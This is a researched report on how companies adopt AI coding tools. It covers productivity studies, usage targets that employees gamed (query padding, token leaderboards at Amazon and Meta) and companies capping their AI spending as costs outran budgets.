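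The side effects lasted after the early gain in speed disappeared. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. One of the three statistical methods showed no decline in quality, and the researchers advise caution about the quality results. All three methods show the early gain in speed and its disappearance.

The messier code seems to have caused part of the slowdown. The researchers estimate that doubling a project's code complexity cuts the lines it adds afterwards by about 65%. But complexity would have had to triple to cancel Cursor's whole benefit, and it rose by less than half. They think it more likely that many developers got excited, then frustrated, and stopped using the tool. The settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, but projects kept a gain in speed in months when developers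 were still editing the file.

### Better tools, a different setting or a longer look?

Study length is the easiest explanation to rule out. The open-source gain had disappeared by the third month, and the mandate study followed developers for at least nine months after first use, which was long enough to detect a similar fade.

Better tools are a more plausible explanation for why the gain lasted. The Cursor projects started with the AI of 2024 and early 2025. A developer at the mandate company who started in July 2025 reached the ninth month in April 2026, after Anthropic had released three stronger models, and each release could have restored a gain that was wearing off. He and colleagues tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each release and found that they did not. The test has little statistical power because only 36 developers were still working without AI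 after the last release. It also can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once.

The tools can't fully explain this, though, because gains from newer ones also faded in some open-source projects. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, repeated the analysis with coding agents, which most projects in their sample adopted around the middle of 2025. Where the agent was the project's first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% on average, and the number of lines added was still well up after six months. Where the project had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor, output rose briefly, but by the sixth month commits were about 35% below the level expected from the comparison group. This second result is fragile because it comes from only 117 projects and 73 comparison projects. Both groups of adopters ended up with more complex code.

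That looks like bad news for employers, since most companies that issued mandates in 2025 and 2026 already had some AI tool in place, but a large study at Microsoft suggests otherwise. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the company's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026 to engineers who had had the older Copilot for years. Engineers who used either agent in the second week of January merged about 24% more pull requests over almost four months than they would have without the agents, according to an estimate based on engineers who used neither.

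The Microsoft gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the researchers report no detectable decline, though a real decline of a third would also fit the data. Another limitation is that people who tried a new tool in its first week are likely to be enthusiasts. All three authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI, and they disclose this as a possible influence on their interpretation.

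Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gain they found lasted and the one in the Cursor study did not. One is that their study covered newer tools. The other is that it followed the same people throughout, whereas the Cursor study followed projects, where the average gain falls as use spreads from keen developers to lukewarm ones. The second reason may well be right. But a mandate is meant to bring in the lukewarm developers, so a company's average gain is likely to fall in the same way.

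The setting probably explains most of the difference, because it affects whether people keep using the tool. An open-source volunteer who gets annoyed with Cursor can simply stop using it, while an employee has a paid licence, colleagues who use the tool and a manager who asks about it. He, Miller and colleagues raise the possibility that mandates keep people using AI despite frustration. The code's age doesn't help explain the open-source result, because about three quarters of the Cursor projects dated from 2022 or later, and at the mandate company AI helped most with code that recent.

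Across the studies, output stays up where people keep using the tool a lot. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five days or more. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, report about 40% more in the heaviest-use weeks of 16,223 Microsoft engineers. Some of the difference arises because engineers do more of everything in busy weeks, though Heilman and colleagues adjusted for coding time.

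A mandate can increase use without making that use helpful. At the medical-device company with the 200-query target, Gong and colleagues found a jump in first-time users, but 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

### Pressure without time to learn

If the gain depends on heavy and skilled use, staff need time to become skilled. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, describe how the demand for output can take that time away. They interviewed 54 developers at a large software company that was pushing AI hard and officially allowed only GitHub Copilot. The developers were 27 pairs of teammates, and usage records from the spring of 2025 showed that one member of each pair used Copilot often and the other rarely.

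Pairing teammates was sensible because it held the codebase, manager and deadlines roughly constant. Frequent users tended to treat Copilot as a colleague who needs instructions and checking, while infrequent users treated it as a better search box. One developer asked the agent to change 15 files, got errors and went back to working by hand. A teammate with similar trouble learned to write longer prompts that explained what had already failed.

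Many of the developers also told the researchers that managers now expected more from them because they had AI. Miller and colleagues call the result the productivity pressure paradox. Management buys a tool and raises its expectations, often by tightening deadlines. Learning to use the tool well would slow developers down for a while, and they don't have time for that, so they return to familiar methods and the promised gain doesn't arrive. One interviewee called this a "chicken or egg problem", because getting better at prompting takes the working time that better prompting is supposed to save.

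The paradox may explain why light users at the mandate company gained nothing, though He and colleagues did not interview them and can't say whether they lacked time or interest. It also helps explain why the company did well on average, since employees had a year to reach the target and an unlimited budget to experiment with. Employees told to double output by the next quarter would have far less time to learn. He and colleagues similarly advise managers to plan over several quarters and invest in intensive use before demanding the target.

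Interviews can suggest how such a trap might work, but they are a poor way to measure how often it occurs. People chose whether to take part, the company's enthusiasm for AI may have influenced their answers, and developers who relied on other AI tools would have counted as infrequent users. Miller and colleagues say the study can't establish cause and effect. Paired developers also had the same manager and similar deadlines but used the tool very differently, so part of the difference lies with the person rather than the pressure. One developer set aside a full day to learn Copilot, while a teammate stuck to uses that others had already tried.

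Managers seem to influence whether people start. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers whose own manager used Copilot CLI had 82% higher odds of trying it, and 22% higher odds of still using it regularly over the first two weeks. Use among the wider group of colleagues under the same senior manager was more strongly associated with trying it. Where more than a quarter of those colleagues already used it, the odds were about three times as high. Some of this is not influence, because similar people tend to work together. Still, the pattern fits what the interviewees asked for, less general encouragement and more demonstrations on their own team's code. One was tired of hearing "use AI, use AI, and AI is going to solve everything".

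Miller and colleagues suggest protecting time for learning, such as through a regular "AI Friday" or a temporary suspension of speed targets. They also suggest having one or two experts per team spend a tenth of their time helping others. They based these ideas on what developers said had helped them, and did not test whether any of the ideas raises output.

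## How do staff respond to a usage target?

Output at the software company in He and colleagues' study rose most for heavy, skilled users, but companies set their targets in queries and tokens because these are easier to count than skill. Many employees who had never tried the tool then try it, and many inflate their usage counts. The clearest evidence of both comes from the Chinese medical-device company, where researchers had the text of every query. The better-known accounts of Amazon and Meta rest on much thinner evidence.

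### What Goodhart's law predicts

Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, applies Goodhart's law to Amazon's token counts: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An employee who sends 200 queries a month by choice probably finds the tool useful. If the company fines anyone who sends fewer than 200, the same total may mean only that the employee wanted to avoid the fine.

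Economists have a version of this idea that concerns effort. Gong and colleagues trace it to Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, while Hoping for B" and to a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A stronger reward for a measured task draws effort away from the others. If the others matter enough, the employer does best to reward the measured task weakly or not at all. If the online shop paid Ines, the hypothetical engineer, by the query, she would lose money on the afternoon she spent helping a new colleague.

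A company can therefore lose information, because its count no longer tracks useful work, and it can also lose the work itself.

Employees at the medical-device company who had run out of work questions were better off padding their query counts than paying the fine. The fine for repeated failures to meet the target was roughly three and a half hours' wages for someone working eight-hour days. An employee who was 60 queries short on the last day of the month could paste in the same question 60 times in well under an hour.

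### KiroRank

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon staff were gaming KiroRank, a leaderboard built by a group of employees that scored colleagues on their activity in Amazon's coding tool Kiro. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, some used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents that can sort email or release code, to run tasks nobody needed. Amazon said the figures did not count in performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that managers looked at them anyway.

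Amazon closed the ranking on May 29. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the ranking's creators had "good intentions" but that inflated token use had cost the company money, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said. He asked staff to use it on customers' and business problems instead, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*.

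Amazon said in its closing notice that it was ending the dashboard because the ranking and its badges were meant to create awareness of what AI can do, and had done so now that people across the company used the tools. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) describes one employee who was told in a performance review that they did not use AI enough. The employee then automated prompts unrelated to the job and called it "the most fun I've had at work". Many comments under the notice asked Amazon to bring the ranking back.

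The employees are anonymous and were guessing at management's motives, but Treadwell's remark about costs supports their guess. The official reason may also be true, because a ranking can get people started with AI and then keep causing waste.

Amazon's description of KiroRank as informal is harder to accept. *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon called it a beta version that only some employees used, and said it discourages using token counts to measure developers' productivity. A spokesperson also said that Amazon does not require teams to use AI tools, although it had a target of 80% of developers using them each week. If a manager raises low AI use in a performance review, an informal ranking can still have official consequences. The employee who automated prompts was reacting to that review as well as to the ranking.

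Amazon then turned to "normalised deployments", its measure of regular AI use for useful code. A deployment is a release of code into running software, and the Miami Herald describes the measure as counting AI-assisted code that ships. This is harder to fake than a token total, because an agent left to summarise a manual overnight uses tokens but releases no code. Goodhart's law still applies, since an engineer could split one release into two or have an agent rewrite code that already worked. Amazon's October 2026 guidelines repeated that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

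### Claudeonomics

One Meta employee built a ranking of coworkers' AI token use on the company's intranet and called it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 heaviest users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, citing The Information). Total use over 30 days passed 60 trillion tokens.

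Nobody outside Meta knows what that usage cost. The Pragmatic Engineer estimates $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, which implies about $15 per million tokens, and suggests that Meta could still have paid more than $100 million after discounts. At $5 per million, the rate Munis uses for Claude Opus 4.6, the same tokens would cost about $300 million.

The heaviest user processed 281 billion tokens in 30 days, about 400 times the average. That works out to about 108,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, every second. Only many agents running at once could process that much, presumably by rereading the same files. The total does not measure whether any of this was useful.

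Meta engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer that people at the top of Meta's AI token leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that this was obvious from their prompts, which colleagues can read. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended heavy spending, saying that the company's best engineer spends the equivalent of a salary on tokens and is "5x to 10x more productive". He gave no data to support this.

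Claudeonomics closed in early April 2026, two days after The Information's story. The Miami Herald wrongly dates the closure to late May, alongside Amazon's. In a farewell note on the dashboard, its makers said it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said that the employee had acted independently and that it had not asked for the removal. The Pragmatic Engineer guesses that Meta had noticed the waste.

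A long-serving Meta engineer gave the newsletter another theory, that the real aim was to increase AI use because records of engineers working with AI could help train Meta's next coding model. No evidence for this has come out. Padded sessions would make poor training data, so gaming the target would have damaged that plan too.

### Pressure without a prize

Many people who pad their totals are trying not to stand out. A Microsoft engineer who admitted to The Pragmatic Engineer to wasting tokens had no interest in the leaderboard, but was fairly new and worried about job security. The methods included asking the AI questions that the documentation already answers, having it prototype features that nobody will build, and giving the agent jobs that would go faster by hand. The engineer said that asking the AI took ten times as long as reading the documentation. This is an example of the effort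 problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

An engineer at Salesforce, a business software company, described an on-screen display that showed each person's spending on AI tools beside an expected minimum. In one week the minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. Another tool showed what any colleague had spent. Developers looked up their teammates' figures and aimed slightly above the average. If most of a team does this, the average keeps rising without management raising the minimum.

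The Pragmatic Engineer presents Shopify as a counter-example. Shopify's 2025 token leaderboard is the earliest identified by the newsletter, and the company later renamed it a "usage dashboard" so that people would not compete for first place. Farhan Thawar, the head of engineering, asks the heaviest spenders what they are building, and an automatic cut-off stops sudden jumps in spending until the employee confirms they were deliberate. These checks would make it embarrassing to inflate usage. However, the evidence for how well they work comes mainly from Thawar, and the later report that Shopify chastises light users suggests some of its staff may feel the same pressure as Microsoft's.

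### Two hundred queries a month

The medical-device company opened its AI assistant to all staff outside production on March 1, 2025. The assistant ran on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adapted to the firm's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. But by the end of the month, only 14.8% of eligible staff had sent a query. On March 31, the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send 200 queries a month.

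| By the end of | Share who had ever used the assistant |
|---|---|
| March (no target) | 14.8% |
| April | 46.0% |
| May | 55.1% |
| June | 59.1% |

The company got many staff to use the assistant for the first time, most of them in the first month. The order reached every branch on the same day, so Gong and colleagues had no comparison group for this part and present it only as a description. The assistant was also just a month old, and some of these staff would have tried it anyway. Still, it is hard to think of anything other than the order that could have tripled the figure in April.

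About four in ten employees had still not sent a single query after three months of warnings and fines. Either branches enforced the rule loosely or many employees preferred the penalty to using the tool.

Employees who used the assistant mostly aimed for the target of 200 queries a month. In months when an employee used it at all, 12% of the totals were exactly 200 and 95% were 220 or lower. If people had used the tool only when it helped, their totals would have varied much more. Use also rose near the end of the month, from about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half to 7% to 8% on each of the last few days.

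The researchers used a language model to sort the queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, and personal or off-task. The model also saw each employee's job, branch and department. As a check, three people sorted a random 1,000 queries by hand, and the model's agreement with their majority view was high (0.815, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). The researchers separately marked a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same person that month.

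Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The true share of padding is probably higher, because this figure excludes repeats that employees reworded slightly and sensible questions whose answers they ignored. Some exact repeats may have been honest second attempts at a better answer, but repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer once the target fell, although the assistant had not changed.

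### What disappeared when the target fell

In July 2025 headquarters halved the target because branches had complained that 200 queries took too much time. Headquarters had not examined the queries before the change, so it was not a response to employees gaming the target. Branches adopted the new target at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under it with employees still under the old one in the same month.

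Their model breaks down each person's monthly count like this:

queries = the employee's usual level + the level common to everyone that month + β × (1 if the branch has switched, 0 if not) + chance

The first two terms do the work of the subtractions in a difference-in-differences comparison, and β is the effect of the lower target.

The comparison is fair only if staff followed their own branch's rule, and according to the logs they did. Query totals clustered around 200 until a branch switched, then around 100. The assistant displayed a running count but not the target, so people in other branches could not learn the target from the screen. Branches did not switch at random. Those that switched had averaged 88 queries per person beforehand, compared with 67 in those that never did, but chance could produce a gap of that size, and usage in the two groups had followed parallel trends before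 the change.

| Queries per employee per month | Effect of the lower target | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |

Halving the target reduced usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. About 26 of those 29 queries (90%) were repeated or off-task. The drop was smaller than the 100-query cut in the target because the average includes all employees, and in nearly half of the monthly records the employee sent no queries.

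The estimated loss of useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero, but a real loss of 14 a month would also fit the data. When the researchers allowed each branch its own underlying trend, the estimated loss grew to 8.7 a month and padding's share of the fall dropped to about 73%.

The small average also combines two opposite changes. Employees who had finished at least one month between 180 and 220 queries under the old rule sent about 20 fewer work-related queries after the change, while everyone else sent about 14 more. Perhaps people who had given up on reaching 200 thought they could reach 100, which is consistent with a brief rise in first-time use when branches switched. The 20 lost queries may have been useful, or they may have been plausible-looking questions written to fill the quota, and it isn't possible to tell which from their text.

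Staff still stopped at the lower target, though less often. About 11% of active users sent exactly 100, but a quarter went past 110, whereas only 5% had gone past 220 under the earlier target. The repeated or off-task share dropped from 31% to 18%. Total AI use fell by almost a third, so a manager who watched only that figure might have concluded that staff were giving up on the assistant.

### Did less padding mean more sales?

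The researchers had individual results only for sales employees, just over 500 people in eight branches. Their monthly sales rose by 7% after their branch lowered the target, with a 95% range from about 1% to 15%. The figure is similar when any one branch is left out.

The drop in padding explains only a small part of that rise. Gong and colleagues found that each repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025% lower sales. Sales staff sent about 28 fewer of them after the change, which would account for 0.7%, a tenth of the 7%. The time saved also explains little, because even at three minutes each, 28 queries take less than an hour and a half a month, under 1% of working time.

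The end-of-month rush may have done more harm than the hours spent on it suggest, if it kept salespeople from customers on important days. Gong and colleagues raise this possibility but cannot separate it from other explanations. The branches that switched may also have changed something else in the same weeks. The result is good evidence that the higher target did not increase sales, but weaker evidence that easing a target raises them by 7%.

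The study provides little evidence about engineers. They were not in the sales sample, they mostly use coding agents instead of a chat assistant, and nobody has run the same comparison on their work. The study also covers only one company, where every branch had a target of either 100 or 200, so it cannot show what would happen with no target or whether 50 would be better still.

### What employees admit to

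Few employers keep the text of queries and let researchers read it, so evidence from elsewhere is mostly self-reported in surveys. In a survey of 1,000 US workers released in September 2026 by Visier, a workforce-analytics firm, 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders. Andrea Derler, a researcher at Visier, said people are more likely to exaggerate when their employer has an AI mandate or seems to judge them on AI use (McEachran, 2026, *Faking it*).

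In an earlier Howdy.com survey of more than 1,000 US professionals, a much lower share, about 16%, said they sometimes pretended to use AI, partly because of pressure from above, Macao News reports. Three quarters said their employers expected them to use it, officially or not, according to BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are*. WalkMe, another business-software company, found that 28.3% of workers in 2026 admitted to bluffing about their AI knowledge in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier, Fortune (2026) reports.

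These figures differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions. None asked about padding a usage count, and bluffing about a skill in a meeting is different from sending fake queries. The surveys support the modest conclusion that a sizeable minority of workers at least misrepresent how they use AI. Derler's point about mandates is plausible but shows only a correlation.

Some employees resist AI adoption. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by Writer, which sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence in which 29% of employees admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Some refused to use the tools, and some tampered with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. WalkMe found that 32.5% of employees had passed off AI-generated work as their own. A company can therefore underestimate its AI use as well as overestimate it. Visier, WalkMe and Writer all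 sell products to employers who worry about AI adoption, which is a reason for caution about the more alarming numbers.

### Is some gaming a fair price?

A defender of targets can accept all of this and still think they are worthwhile. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, considered the behavior reported at Amazon unhealthy but told Roytburg that people are "rigid in how they do things" and that most will not try something new without an incentive. Gong and colleagues also say that limited gaming may be tolerable if a target overcomes that reluctance. At their company, 44% of the staff covered by the order sent a first query in the three months after it, and a defender might accept a third of queries being junk in exchange for that.

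The case for the target was good in April and weakened each month. New users were 31.2% of staff in April, 9.1% in May and about 4% in June, but staff had to fill the quota again every month. By July the target was still producing the full amount of padding and very few new users. Halving it then removed mostly padding and did not visibly discourage anyone from starting. So by that point, at least the second hundred queries were not worth requiring. It is unknown whether an opening target of 100 would have brought in as many new users. A company could find out by giving different branches different targets from the start.

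Getting staff to start using AI also brings less benefit than it might seem. Light users at the software company in He and colleagues' study gained nothing measurable, and most people at the medical-device company stopped as soon as they reached the target. A higher target does not make these people skilled users, because the easiest way to meet it is to pad their usage further. A company that only wants staff to try the tools could ask for just that, as Coinbase did with its one-week deadline, which staff could fake only once.

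How much an employer loses when staff pad their usage also depends on how they do it. A salesperson who pads a chat quota wastes working time but uses very little computing. An engineer can leave agents running overnight without losing any working time, while the employer pays for the tokens. At Munis's figure of $5 per million tokens, the heaviest user on Claudeonomics would have cost Meta $1.4 million in a month.

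## Why did companies cap spending on AI tools?

Companies capped spending on AI tools mainly because the bills exceeded their budgets. Suppliers began charging per token around the time engineers started handing whole tasks to coding agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots. Most of the known caps date from the spring and summer of 2026. The caps slowed the growth in spending, often without reducing how much staff used AI.

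### From a price per seat to a meter

Most employees used to get AI through a subscription with a fixed monthly price per person, or through a pilot project with a spending limit, according to Wallstreetcn's *企业AI账单失控* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Individuals still buy subscriptions from OpenAI and Anthropic for $10 to $200 a month. Tan's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) explains that the supplier cuts them off when they reach their usage limit. Under a fixed price, an engineer who runs an agent all night costs the employer nothing extra.

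Agents made flat fees a bad deal for suppliers. GitHub froze new sign-ups for its Copilot assistant because agents used more than its pricing could support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending*). Anthropic dropped its flat fee and now charges for agents by the token, Fortune (2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water.

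Usage-based billing moves the cost of heavy use from the supplier to the customer, and customers find that cost hard to estimate in advance, The Information reports. The bank Citi moved from a flat AI subscription to usage-based billing in June 2026, and on June 24 it switched off Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for its staff. Those models were the main cause of the bank's high consumption, according to an internal email obtained by 404 Media and summarised in Nolan (2026), *Major Companies Throttle Employee AI Access as Costs Exceed Budgets*.

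### How one task uses a million tokens

Each time an agent reads a file or runs a test, it sends the model another request, and that request contains the whole conversation so far. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, an account by one of Uber's senior engineers, splits the bill into six factors that multiply:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

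A turn is one instruction from a person and everything the AI does in response. A chatbot usually needs one request to the model per turn, while an agent may need dozens.

Suppose that Ines, the hypothetical engineer with the broken discount codes, has an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each step adds 5,000 more, such as a file or a test result. The first request contains 20,000 tokens, the second 25,000 and the twentieth 115,000. Her employer pays for the sum:

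20,000 + 25,000 + … + 115,000 = 1,350,000 tokens

At $5 per million tokens, the price Munis gives for Claude Opus 4.6, the fix costs $6.75. A single question to a chatbot with the same 20,000 tokens attached would cost 10 cents. Cost rises faster than the number of steps, so doubling the steps from 20 to 40 raises the total to 4.7 million tokens, three and a half times as many.

Suppliers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store the part of a conversation that the model has already processed and charge a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price. With five-minute storage, Ines's 20 steps cost about $1.34. If she takes a coffee break of more than five minutes just before the last step, the stored text expires, the model has to process the history again, and the total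 rises to $1.97. With one-hour storage, the total is $1.77 with or without the break. Uber switched to one-hour storage after finding that its engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes.

All these sums leave out the text that the model writes, for which suppliers charge several times as much per token.

Users don't see much of what their requests cost. At Uber, an agent with more than 100 tools installed sent 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of tool descriptions with every request, whether or not it used the tools. Medisetty also describes a database query that returned 50 rows of a wide table. The query used 1.43 million tokens when the model handled each step itself, and 900 when a script fetched the data and returned a summary. At $5 per million tokens, the first method cost about $7 and the second less than half a cent.

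### Cheaper tokens, bigger bills

Spending on language models has doubled since late 2025, even though the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023 on an index by the data firm Silicon Data. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both figures, along with an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token prices halved in the year to December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%. Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price makes the bill 2.75 times as large.

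Rogelberg compares this to the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that coal consumption soared even though steam engines had become more efficient. The comparison is only partly right, because companies also moved to more expensive products, a shift that an average price doesn't show. Anthropic's Fable costs twice as much as its earlier Opus, and a consultant told Tan that many employees use the strongest model for everything.

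Forecasters expect the pattern to continue. The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2030 suppliers will pay nearly 90% less to run a very large model than in 2025 but will not pass on the whole saving, Angelo reports. Goldman Sachs expects agents to increase token use 24-fold by 2030. Even if customers' prices fell by 90%, using 24 times as many tokens would make their bills 2.4 times as large.

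Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, gave ABC News an example of what this means for a large company. If each developer costs $200 a month in tokens and the company has 20,000 developers, it pays:

$200 × 20,000 = $4 million a month, or $48 million a year

Spending $200 per developer per month is ordinary for Claude Code. *TokenBudgeting*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), cites Anthropic documentation that puts the average at $150 to $250. Wang added that token costs at many of the big businesses Bain advises were doubling almost every other month. At that pace, a company spending $4 million a month in January would spend about $32 million a month by July. Bain has a financial interest here, since it earns money from companies that worry about such costs.

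### Uber's four-month budget

In April 2026 Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Uber had encouraged engineers to use Claude Code as much as possible and had ranked them by how much they used it. Willison (2026) points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. The overrun was therefore partly a forecasting error, and Uber would probably still have overspent without the rankings, but by less.

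Uber's cap became public on June 2. *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, Uber had limited every employee to $1,500 a month in tokens for each coding tool and had introduced the limits "in recent months". Each tool has a separate budget, so an engineer who used both Cursor and Claude Code could spend $3,000 a month. Engineers could also ask for more, and Uber decided case by case, according to Huang and colleagues.

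By late August, Uber was describing a softer policy. Medisetty writes that Uber wanted to avoid strict caps, so it gives each engineer one spending tier shared across all interactive coding tools. Engineers get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve a higher tier. He does not give the amounts, and it is unclear whether the tiers replaced the $1,500 limit. Naga said in August that Uber had cut its unit costs without restricting access. That is hard to reconcile with the $1,500 limit, unless so few engineers reached it that Naga did not consider it a restriction.

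### Microsoft's popular tool

Microsoft gave thousands of employees access to Claude Code in December 2025, including designers and project managers who had never written code. In May 2026, The Verge reported the cancellation of most of those licences. This affected the division responsible for Windows, Outlook and Teams, which was to move to Copilot CLI by the end of June. Developers preferred Claude Code, and Copilot CLI still lacked some of its features, according to The Decoder.

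Unnamed sources said Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licenses partly to save money before its financial year ended on June 30. Rajesh Jha, the executive in charge of the division, gave a different reason in a memo, writing that Copilot CLI was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*. Tom Warren of The Verge also said that Claude Code's popularity had undermined Copilot CLI.

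Microsoft's wish to promote Copilot CLI explains its choice of measure better than cost does. If it had only wanted to save money, it could have capped Claude Code, as Uber did. It also kept Anthropic's models available inside Copilot CLI, presumably still paying something for them. Cost was a real worry, though, and helps explain the timing. By June, chief executive Satya Nadella was pushing employees towards more efficient models, The Deep View reports, and departments got token budgets in July. Both motives gave Microsoft reason to reduce Claude Code use, since each extra hour raised the bill and made Microsoft's own product look worse.

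According to Angelo's headline on the Microsoft case, AI costs more than human employees. This claim is based on a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, that his team spends far more on computing than on staff. Catanzaro runs a deep-learning team, which needs much more computing than ordinary software engineers do.

### Meta, Walmart and AT&T

Meta announced its limits on June 9, 2026, in a memo to about 6,000 employees. Managers had seen an "exponential increase" in AI use and expected to spend billions of dollars in 2026 on internal use alone. Meta was building a platform to track each worker's spending in real time, set budgets and limits, and send alerts about unusual jumps, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026).

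Meta's memo mostly described plans, though several headlines that month described caps on staff spending as already in place. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* reports that budgets and allocations were to follow in 2027. Meta made one change sooner, telling engineers to use its own coding assistant, MetaCode, instead of outside tools where possible, according to Tan.

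The figure of billions is plausible. Huang and colleagues estimate that Meta was using tokens worth at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, which comes to $4.25 billion for the 85,000 people on the Claudeonomics ranking, before any discount. The memo, quoted in Parekh's *Meta steps back from AI 'tokenmaxxing'*, also acknowledged that individuals and teams had "limited visibility into and control over" their AI use. Employees had been able to look up their rank in tokens, but apparently few knew what those tokens cost.

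Walmart's limits also applied to employees outside engineering. It had given staff unlimited tokens in a tool that makes spreadsheets and presentations, but by early June it had switched them to a controlled allowance, Wallstreetcn reports. The amounts are not public.

The same article mentions an unnamed company that spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits. At $5 per million tokens, that would be 100 trillion tokens, well above the 60 trillion that all of Meta used in 30 days. Output tokens cost more, so the total would be lower, but the story is still hard to believe without the company's name.

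AT&T began limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot in June, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief AI officer, Andy Markus, told Tan that companies can save as much as 90% by choosing less advanced models, and that most tasks do not need the newest one. AT&T's engineers still use the strongest models for some work.

According to a leaked memo, the consulting firm Accenture pays for Claude centrally at $29 per person per month, and project budgets must cover anything above that, with authorisation. Some staff had been spending up to $1,000 a month. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) reports that Accenture told Forbes that reports of a firm limit were incorrect and that the $29 illustrated one part of its funding. In leaked audio, Accenture staff had blamed soaring token use across the industry partly on people turning PDF files into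 slides, according to 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*.

### Did the press exaggerate the retreat?

In findings published on June 30, Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis call the headlines about corporate AI spending "overblown" and attribute the trouble at Uber and Meta to poor incentives and lax oversight. They talked to more than 50 companies by phone, on Slack and at a conference held by the data company Databricks. They expect companies to keep increasing their spending in the second half of 2026.

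Most of the companies SemiAnalysis talked to had a hard cap. SemiAnalysis argues that caps do little to total demand because a small number of companies do most of the spending. It cites figures from Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending. A Ramp customer at the 99th percentile spends almost $90,000 a year per employee on AI, one at the 90th percentile about $7,300, and the median customer $136. A cap at the median company therefore has almost no effect on total demand, and SemiAnalysis thinks the heaviest spenders are unlikely to cut back. Even within a company, most employees never come near their limit.

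SemiAnalysis's account warrants caution because the company sells a forecasting model of the AI market to investors, and people who attend a Databricks conference are more likely than most to work for enthusiastic buyers of AI. Jason Hiner, a journalist who interviewed executives at the same conference, came away with the opposite impression, that companies "are panicking about token costs" (Hiner, in *Why token panic is reshaping AI*). The two accounts are compatible, since companies can panic about costs because their spending keeps growing.

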